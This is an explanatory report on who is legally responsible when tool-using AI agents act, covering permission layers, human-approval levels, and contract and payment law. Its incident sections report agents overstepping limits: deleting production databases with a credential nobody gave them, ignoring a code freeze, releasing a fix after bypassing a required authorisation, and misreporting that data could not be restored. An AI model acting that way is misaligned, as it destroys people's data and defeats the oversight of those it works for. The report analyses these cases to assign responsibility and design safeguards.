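# Responsibility for what tool-using AI agents do, and when a person should approve their actions

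## What a tool-using agent is and which companies stand behind it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is any other program the model can run, such as one that runs database commands, sends email, edits files or makes payments. An agent takes actions itself, often many in a row, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Businesses now use agents to write and release code, answer customers and handle IT requests. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features as some degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps.

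When an agent's action does harm, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of the software firm PocketOS, several companies may have contributed. One may have trained the model, another built the agent, and a third given it access to the data. Who should pay and whether a person should have had to approve the action first depend on how the software works and who could have stopped the action.

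### From a sentence to a command

A language model only produces output, so other software has to carry out any action, such as deleting a record. An agent is the loop that connects the two. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the basic form. The developer's application sends the model a request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application runs the tool and sends the result back along with the earlier conversation. The loop repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, usually a final answer.

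Take an invented case. An employee of a small software firm types "clean up old test accounts" to an agent that has access to the firm's PostgreSQL database. The sentence defines neither "old" nor "test". The model might begin with a harmless tool call that lists the columns of the accounts table. The result shows a column marking test accounts and another holding the date of the last login. From these the model settles on a meaning (test accounts that nobody has used for a year) and its next tool call contains this command:

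```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE is_test = true AND last_login < '2025-12-05';
```

According to PostgreSQL's manual page *DELETE*, the command removes every row that satisfies the WHERE condition and returns a count, such as "DELETE 214". Unless the command also returns the deleted rows, that count is the only evidence the model has when it reports success. If the model had left out the WHERE line, the command would have emptied the table. Even a correctly written command can still delete the wrong rows, for example, if the sales team set up demonstration accounts under the test marker and some of those customers later began to pay.

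Software can block the deletion at several points, the earliest of which is the tool list. Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool server to offer a shorter list to a caller with fewer rights. If no tool on the list can write to the database, the model cannot delete anything from it.

Next comes the agent software. In the kit that Anthropic offers for building agents on Claude Code, its coding agent, a tool call passes through up to six steps in a fixed order:

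1. custom checks that the developer has written;
2. rules that forbid a call;
3. rules that demand confirmation;
4. the general permission mode of the session;
5. rules that allow a call;
6. a callback, which puts whatever remains undecided to a person or another program.

The order of the steps matters because a call that an earlier step approves never reaches the callback. If a developer puts all the safety checks there, such calls bypass them without warning. One mode approves nearly every call that no earlier step has stopped or sent for confirmation. In that mode, the agent can write files and run system commands even if the developer has pre-approved only the file-reading tool.

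The remaining checks lie with the tool. The protocol requires tool servers to validate inputs and control access, and PostgreSQL requires the account running the command to have the DELETE privilege on the table and the right to read any columns the condition uses. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny tool calls. Tool providers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, a feature the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed in a March blog post. But the specification requires client software to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

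An access check tests whether an employee may run a command, not whether the command does what the employee meant. The DELETE privilege allows a careful command as well as one that has no WHERE clause and so deletes every row. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. This is a reason to check again at each call.

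### What an agent can do and how much it decides alone

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how much it decides for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. IMDA gives the example of software engineering agents. An agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't write files or access external systems, has a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

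Distinguishing action-space from autonomy helps in choosing a safeguard. If the firm removes the database account's DELETE privilege, the action-space shrinks, and the agent can't delete a row through that account even if it misreads "old". If the firm instead writes "always ask before deleting" into the agent's instructions, this reduces autonomy only as far as the model follows the instruction. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool over prompts that tell the agent not to use it.

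An approval rule can fail in the same way when the agent has another route to its goal. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, gives a real example. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering, who was off work in a different time zone, to authorise the change. The agent found a workaround and released the fix without the authorisation.

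The actions available to some agents are hard even to list. A computer-use agent works through a screen, clicking and typing as a person would, so it can do almost anything a person could do on the same machine with the same logins.

On the human side, Singapore's May 2026 framework distinguishes four levels of involvement. The firm's clean-up request would go differently at each:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action. Even the query that lists the table's columns has to wait.
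- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. The query runs, and the DELETE command waits.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. IMDA's examples are deleting a whole database and paying more than a set amount, so a command that removes 214 rows from one table might well run without anyone looking.
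- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval. Someone may audit its actions afterwards, by which time the rows have gone.

A business that says it has "a human in the loop" could mean any of the first three, so the claim is vague unless the business also names the actions that wait for approval.

### The chain of companies

Up to seven kinds of party can be involved in that one DELETE command. The model developer trains the model. The tool provider runs the service that the agent calls, in this case a database host. The platform supplies the agent, or the service on which others build and run agents. A system builder uses a platform to assemble a particular agent and may sell it on. The deployer is the business that uses the agent for its own purposes and gives it access to systems, and the user is the person who types the request. A third party is anyone affected by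 the action who has no contract about the agent with those who supply or use it. An example would be a client of one of the firm's customers, whose files were in a deleted account.

The table draws on the discussion paper's annex, which IMDA offers as a working document and not as a set of legal definitions.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety testing, guardrails in the model, stated limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model, though it can cut off customers who reach the model through its servers |
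| Tool provider | The tool's code, access controls, rate limits, security | When an agent will call the tool, and for what purpose |
| Platform | Terms of use, which models and applications it hosts, platform security | The final form of an agent that someone else builds on it, and that agent's use |
| System builder | The agent's standing instructions, choice of tools, sequence of tasks, approval and logging features | How the deployer uses and relies on the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
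| Deployer | The use case, read, write and delete permissions, oversight procedures | Design flaws in a bought-in system, outages at tool providers |
| User | The request, any monitoring, any approvals assigned to that person | Design flaws, outages |
| Third party | Almost nothing beforehand; it can challenge the outcome or seek a remedy | Every decision along the chain |

Along this chain, the companies with more power over the model know less about how it is used. The model developer has the most influence over the model's general behavior but knows little about where it will be used. The deployer knows that the accounts table holds current customers' records but cannot retrain the model. The database host may receive only a valid command from an account with the right privilege, without the request that prompted it.

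One company often holds several of these roles. A business that builds an agent for its own staff is both system builder and deployer. Who holds which role can also change from one tool call to the next. With most tools on Claude, the customer's application runs the operation and so has a chance to block it. With a few, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer usually learns of it after it is complete. In those calls, Anthropic is both model developer and tool provider. When something goes wrong, asking who controlled that step is therefore more useful than asking what kind of company each one is.

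People disagree about how much weight that control should carry. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, divides the loop into nine steps and assigns responsibility at each to whoever receives something and could refuse it. The model provider can refuse the prompt, the company that assembled the agent can decline to act on the model's reply, and the tool can deny access. On this view, ultimate responsibility falls on the agent's owner, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the service. This approach helps identify every point at which someone could have stopped an action, but it is less convincing as a rule about who should pay, since a deployer may be free to reject a model's output without being able to tell that it is dangerous. Some members of the Singapore group argued that model developers have the most control over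 their models and should take robust measures at the source. Others thought that developers could reasonably guard only against general risks, because nobody can anticipate every use. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

"Responsibility", "accountability" and "legal liability" are often used interchangeably, but they can apply to different people. Responsibility for a task means having to do it. Accountability means having to explain how it was done and answer for the result. Legal liability means having to pay for any harm that results.

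A case study in IMDA's framework describes how PwC Singapore separates responsibility from accountability for an agent that drafts internal reports. A technical team is responsible for building and monitoring the application, and the staff who use it are responsible for reviewing its drafts. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. This internal division sets out employees' duties, but it does not determine whether an outsider who suffers a loss can recover money, or from which company. In the clean-up case, an engineer might have been responsible for setting the agent's database permissions and the head of IT accountable for them, while any legal claim was brought against the firm.

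No court can order an AI agent to pay, because it is not a legal person. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties. Nor is an AI agent an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person with authority to deal with others on someone else's behalf. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the idea of giving AI systems some form of legal personality. The legal news site Legal Cheek (2025) reported that the Commission called this a "potentially radical option" and proposed no specific reform. The Commission was concerned about "liability gaps", meaning harms for which no person or company is liable.

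For now, any compensation has to come from the people and companies in the chain, and the law has two main ways of making them pay.

Fault-based liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Its most common form is negligence, in which the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable type of loss.

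Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if no one proves carelessness. The injured person must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm and, in a product liability claim, that the product was defective.

Suppose the clean-up command destroys files belonging to the customer's client. A negligence claim against the firm would depend partly on whether a careful business would have let an agent delete live accounts unsupervised. Under strict liability, the firm's care would not matter, and the dispute would be about what caused the loss and which company in the chain is legally liable for it.

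## Tracing a deleted database back to the parties who could have stopped it

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent the company was using deleted its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud host, Railway, stored the data.

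The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both writers had something to defend. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Railway's post also promotes its products for agents. Still, the two accounts match on most of the sequence of events, including the exact command.

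### From a staging task to a missing database

Neither account gives clock times for the steps before the deletion, so their order is clearer than their timing. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that one program supplied login details that another did not accept. Although nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

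To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software act on an account without a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token.

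The agent then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the volume, which held production data. The token was valid, so Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) ran the deletion immediately. Crane says it took nine seconds.

The agent's reason for doing this is less certain. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about details the chatbot had supplied. That caution is justified because a model explaining an earlier action writes new text to fit the conversation and may have no record of what produced the command. The token and the request are therefore much better evidence than the motive the agent gave.

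Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

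The accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane found that Railway stored a volume's backups inside that same volume, and Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. On 27 April Crane posted that Cooper had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore probably the outage and the emergency work rather than the three months of lost records that Crane first reported.

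### Which party held which safeguard

One way to analyse such a case is to work backwards from the finished action, asking at each step who could have refused it or made it reversible. Burgess's nine steps cover the first part of this. Adding the cost of each safeguard makes the list more useful, since it is hard to blame a company for leaving out one that would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented.

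| Party | What it controlled | Missing safeguard | What the safeguard would have cost | What it said or changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | The model's training, including how readily it stops to ask | Reliable refusal to use a credential nobody had given it, or to delete unasked | More training and testing, more interruptions for all users, and still no guarantee | No statement that Tom's Hardware had seen by its report of the recovery |
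| Cursor (agent's maker) | The software that decides which of the model's commands run | A check outside the model that held this request for a person | Development work and more approval prompts, many for harmless requests | No statement that Tom's Hardware had seen by its report of the recovery |
| Railway (host) | The API, the types of token, the storage of backups | A delay before deletions through the API became final; a clear warning about the token's reach | Little for the delay, which its dashboard already had; some design work for the warning | Recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups, promised to review how it presents tokens |
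| PocketOS (deployer) | Which token it created, where it kept it, what the agent could read, any extra backups | A token the agent could not reach; a recent backup held elsewhere | Perhaps an hour's work for the token; a storage bill and occasional test restores for the backup | Restored an old backup, contacted lawyers, called for confirmations, narrower tokens and separate backups |

Most of the costs are estimates, but we have direct evidence for Railway's. Anyone who deleted a volume through its web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, and another post by Abdelwahab describes the software behind that delay. Railway gave the API the same grace period within days of the incident. A company reply in sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms the change.

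Another customer had lost its data through the same gap less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported that on 13 April the customer found two volumes attached to one database, tried to remove the spare, and deleted the production data through the same API call. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The reply has no exact date, so it does not prove that Railway's staff had noticed the danger before 24 April. It does show that an ordinary human mistake could also permanently delete data through the API.

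Railway's delay protects against only one kind of deletion. A customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, in another support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway answered that the two situations were very different because its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume through its own API. The clean-up command in the previous section's invented case would also have run inside the database, so the delay would not have protected against it.

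### The founder's fault or the suppliers'

The case against Crane begins with PocketOS leaving a token with power over its whole account in a file that an agent could read. One user in the sungkhum thread wrote that anyone who keeps such keys out of random files should be fine. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway had documented that deleting a volume would delete its backups. And it relied partly on written prohibitions that the model could fail to follow. Crane writes that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, but does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, which would matter a great deal in any dispute.

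Some critics blame PocketOS for more than the evidence supports. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults the company for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent production access. But according to Crane, the agent was assigned a task in staging and found its own way to production. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent "found" the token on the user's machine. PocketOS was careless to make that access possible, but that is different from choosing to grant it.

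Crane's case against the suppliers is that PocketOS did roughly what they tell developers to do. It paid for a leading model, wrote safety rules into the project and used a tool advertised as having "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop harmful commands. Crane also points out that a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until a person approves. The bug shows that Cursor's controls had failed before, but not that Plan Mode was switched on, or failed, at PocketOS.

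The explicit rule that the agent quoted and admitted to breaking covers destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code. A request to delete a disk at a cloud host is not a git command, which weakens one of Crane's strongest-sounding points. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose and applied it to the disk as well, but a deployer cannot count on a model to do so.

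The evidence against Railway is stronger. Its API ran a permanent deletion that its dashboard would have delayed, and the company was already encouraging customers to connect agents. Abdelwahab's defence is that the API carried out a properly authenticated request, as automated scripts had long relied on it to do. That is a fair reason not to require a typed confirmation, which could break scripts that run without a person, but a poor reason to leave out the delay, because a script can send the request and carry on while the data stays recoverable.

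The two sides also disagree about tokens. Crane says every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even one limited to the production environment could have let the agent delete the production volume. Only a token limited to domain changes would clearly have blocked the deletion request.

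Both cases can be right, because any of several changes would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. If the token had been out of reach, the agent could not have sent the request. If deletion had been delayed by 48 hours, Crane, who raised the alarm within ten minutes, could have undone it. A nightly backup elsewhere would have limited the loss to a day's bookings. It is harder to judge whether an approval prompt in Cursor would have helped, because the person would have seen a volume's ID number and might have made the same wrong guess as the agent. Railway's omission looks the least excusable, since the company had already built the remedy, but PocketOS could have protected itself without waiting for Railway. Neither finding determines what the rental firms' own customers could claim, or how much of its loss PocketOS could recover under its contracts.

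### Three other reported deletions

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that both supplies a coding agent and hosts the software it builds, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. Like Crane's project rules, the freeze told the agent not to act but left it able to. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that it could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit held the safeguards that were split between Cursor and Railway in the PocketOS case, so it had fewer grounds for blaming another company.

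The July 2026 case involved a less obvious mistake. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's live database, hosted on Supabase. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian security news article, that the agent was using Prisma, a toolkit for managing database structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. For this, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for this copy.

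Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the database structure from outdated files. Two tables were missing afterward because the old files did not include them. The agent itself reported the damage to the developer, who recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), Prisma's own explanation, calls such losses "tool failures" and not really agent failures. Prisma's software wiped the shadow database at every run without a confirmation prompt, and the only protection against entering the wrong address was a warning in the documentation. Madden is promoting a new version that needs no shadow database, but is also admitting a fault in Prisma's older software. That fault does not clear the developer, who had given the agent unrestricted access to the only live copy.

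Prisma had already built an approval step for agents. *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that Prisma's reset command would require explicit confirmation when it detected tools such as Claude Code or Cursor. On 17 July 2026, eleven days before the loss, Prisma (2026) extended the check to a second command that can destroy data. Neither change covered `migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The danger came from the address the agent supplied, but Prisma required confirmation only for particular commands.

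The third case may not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, noted that day that the claim rested on those sources, and that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, retold the story as another AI deletion, although the article's subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

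Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that by 19 October TV4 had investigated and concluded that a person had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut the season and the premiere moved to 2027. TV4's finding deserves more weight than an unnamed source's account, though the broadcaster has not had to defend it in public against Mastiff or anyone else. In both accounts, the backup failed. Someone was responsible for that backup, and a better one would have saved the edit whether a person or an AI deleted it.

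### Why incident reports give no failure rate

A well-documented incident can show that a particular failure is possible and which protections were missing. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent can find a credential nobody meant it to use, and the Prisma case shows that a command with an innocent name can empty a live database. If the company fixes the problem soon afterwards, the report is also good evidence of how hard the fix was. Incident reports are weaker evidence about causes, because removing any of several conditions might have prevented the loss, and the people best placed to describe those conditions often have the most to lose by being honest.

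Errors also accumulate as others retell the story. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and records "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. Railway's later recovery contradicts at least part of that. One report listed under Incident 1676 dates the deletion to early August, but Antipov had published an account of it on 30 July.

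Even a perfectly accurate collection of incidents could not show how often agents delete data by mistake, because it would not count the times agents could have deleted data but didn't. Suppose three such deletions occurred in a year. If agents had worked with access to live data 100,000 times, the rate would be 3 in 100,000. If they had done so 100 million times, the rate would be a thousand times lower, but the incident reports would be the same.

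The count of failures is also unreliable. A dramatic loss reaches the press when the company's founder posts about it, but a firm that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The AI Incident Database groups similar events as "variants" under the first one reported, so its number of entries isn't meant to show how many events occurred. The television case could wrongly raise the count if someone recorded the first headline and missed the correction.

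To say that agents are more dangerous than the engineers they replace, we would need to know how often each group makes such mistakes when doing comparable work with comparable access. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April made much the same mistake as Cursor's agent, through the same API, but got a forum reply, while the agent's mistake was covered internationally.

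## When an agent promises, contracts or pays in a business's name

A promise made by an AI agent is harder for a business to undo than the loss of a database, which it can often restore from a backup without asking anyone. Once the agent has offered a customer a refund, accepted an order or sent a payment, someone outside the business may have acted on it, and the law may protect that person. Much depends on whether the law attributes the agent's act to the business, which means treating it as the business's own.

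### When an agent's words count as the business's

Under existing law, whether one person can make commitments for another depends on authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to apply the rules on authority to AI agents, even though software is not an agent in the legal sense. Actual authority is what the business has permitted, through instructions and settings or by repeatedly letting the agent do the same kind of task. Apparent authority arises when something the business did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. If a business knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, a court may also treat it as having approved the act, which is called ratification.

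Apparent authority is the main danger for a deployer. Suppose a firm tells its sales agent never to discount by more than 10%, then has it negotiate with customers on the firm's website, where it offers someone 30% off. The agent had no actual authority to make that offer, but the customer couldn't have known about the limit.

The best-known decision about an automated system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims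 after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the argument, writing that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

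Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The decision is narrow, and a small claims tribunal does not bind higher courts. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A deployer that had tested its system thoroughly could therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, which leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have helped.

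### Contracts that nobody has read

An agent that places an order may also create a contract. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) largely answers the objection that a contract needs two parties who intend to make it and that software has no intentions. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act.

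Under Maine's version of section 14, the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one if the person is free to refuse and has reason to know that the next click will complete the deal. The necessary intention comes from the people who program and use the software, so if a company sets its computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, the order is the company's.

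A business that regrets its agent's purchase therefore can't get out of the contract merely by showing that no employee looked at it. But ordinary contract law still determines the terms and the effect of most mistakes, so section 14 does not make every automated contract enforceable.

UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a business's software. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100, and the ordering agent offers no chance to catch or correct the error, the customer can undo the order. To do so, they must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The business can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem with a confirmation screen. The rule doesn't help a business whose own agent orders 1,000 by mistake.

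An agent may accept a website's terms without its user ever seeing them. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, suggests that agents pause and show the terms to a person, or at least record what they accepted. Even with the user's permission, an agent may also need the website's. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet agent, which logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court reasoned that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to a federal appeals court.

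### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on what happens when an agent makes a terrible bargain is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), although it concerned ordinary trading software, not AI. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically.

In April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of its standing orders. The program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped generating new orders. With few orders left to compare, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price available.

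B2C2's software set the price at 10 bitcoin per ether, a fallback it used when it could not read enough orders from the exchange. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the exchange charged two customers about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing to a term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract when one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew, or in some circumstances should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

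Four of the five judges considered what the programmer knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so a court could infer from what the software did what the programmer had meant it to do. The four judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They would also count anything he learned before the contract was made.

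The programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the company if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely. The contracts therefore stood. The majority also thought the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm, they could not ask the court to review the price afterwards.

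Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he thought the answer was plainly that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that B2C2 could return its windfall without harming itself or anyone else.

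Mance's test gives the more sensible result on these facts. But as IMDA's legal working group pointed out, the test would leave traders less certain that a deal was final, because that would depend on what a court later considered commercially reasonable.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent because it relies on someone having chosen the number 10. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and there may be no line of code that sets its price. For example, a supplier might mistakenly list a $4,000 pump at $40, and a buyer's agent might order fifty. The buyer's staff, having only told the agent to restock when prices were good, would not know about the error, and neither would the people who trained the model or built the agent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, discusses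 whose state of mind should count in such a case.

If nobody's knowledge counts, the buyer keeps the pumps because its agent did something nobody had planned. IMDA's group noticed the risk that a business could avoid responsibility by pointing to its own agent's unpredictability. Even if the agent's log contains a note such as "price looks wrong, order quickly", that note, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", may not give the real reason for the order. A court would still have to decide whether software's "knowledge" can count as its owner's.

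Mance's test works better here, since any reasonable buyer would be suspicious of a pump at 1% of its usual price. But the test comes from a dissent, and the majority's reasoning was about deterministic software. It is still unclear how courts will treat an AI agent's mistakes.

### What makes a payment authorised

Payments involve an extra party, the bank or other payment provider. Consumer law often makes the provider bear the loss from an unauthorised payment, so who bears the loss depends largely on whether the payment counts as unauthorised. A business paying from its own account usually has less of this protection and relies more on its contract with the bank. The consumer rules still matter to businesses that supply shopping agents or sell to people who use them.

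In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Until then, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*.

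The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, which leaves open whether the rule covers software. The regulation's text, as reproduced by the legal monitoring service Lexaris, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. A bank could argue that the consumer made the payment using the agent as a tool, or that the consumer had given access to the company behind the agent, which is a person under the regulation. On either argument, the consumer would bear the loss as far as the bank is concerned. The second argument has some support from *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case that Frankfurt Kurnit describes, in which a US court let claims proceed on the theory that the supplier of AI hiring tools was itself the employers' agent.

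The result is different if a thief obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud, because the commentary treats the thief's transfers as unauthorised. Credit cards come under a separate regulation. Regulation E protects consumers' accounts, so a company paying from a business account doesn't have this protection, although the website State of AI warns that companies may also lose it by giving an agent payment credentials.

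Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the UK rules based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the provider. Pinsent Masons notes that UK providers generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, but that it is unclear who pays when an agent makes an error. The rules suit a person who reviews a payment and presses "confirm". Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that an agent may instead be interpreting standing objectives, such as paying every invoice that matches an approved order.

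Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on agents that exceed a customer's spending limit. It suggested a possible analogy with authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The analogy is imperfect because an agent can overspend without a criminal being involved. In July, the UK government opened its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*, the government asks how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for agents.

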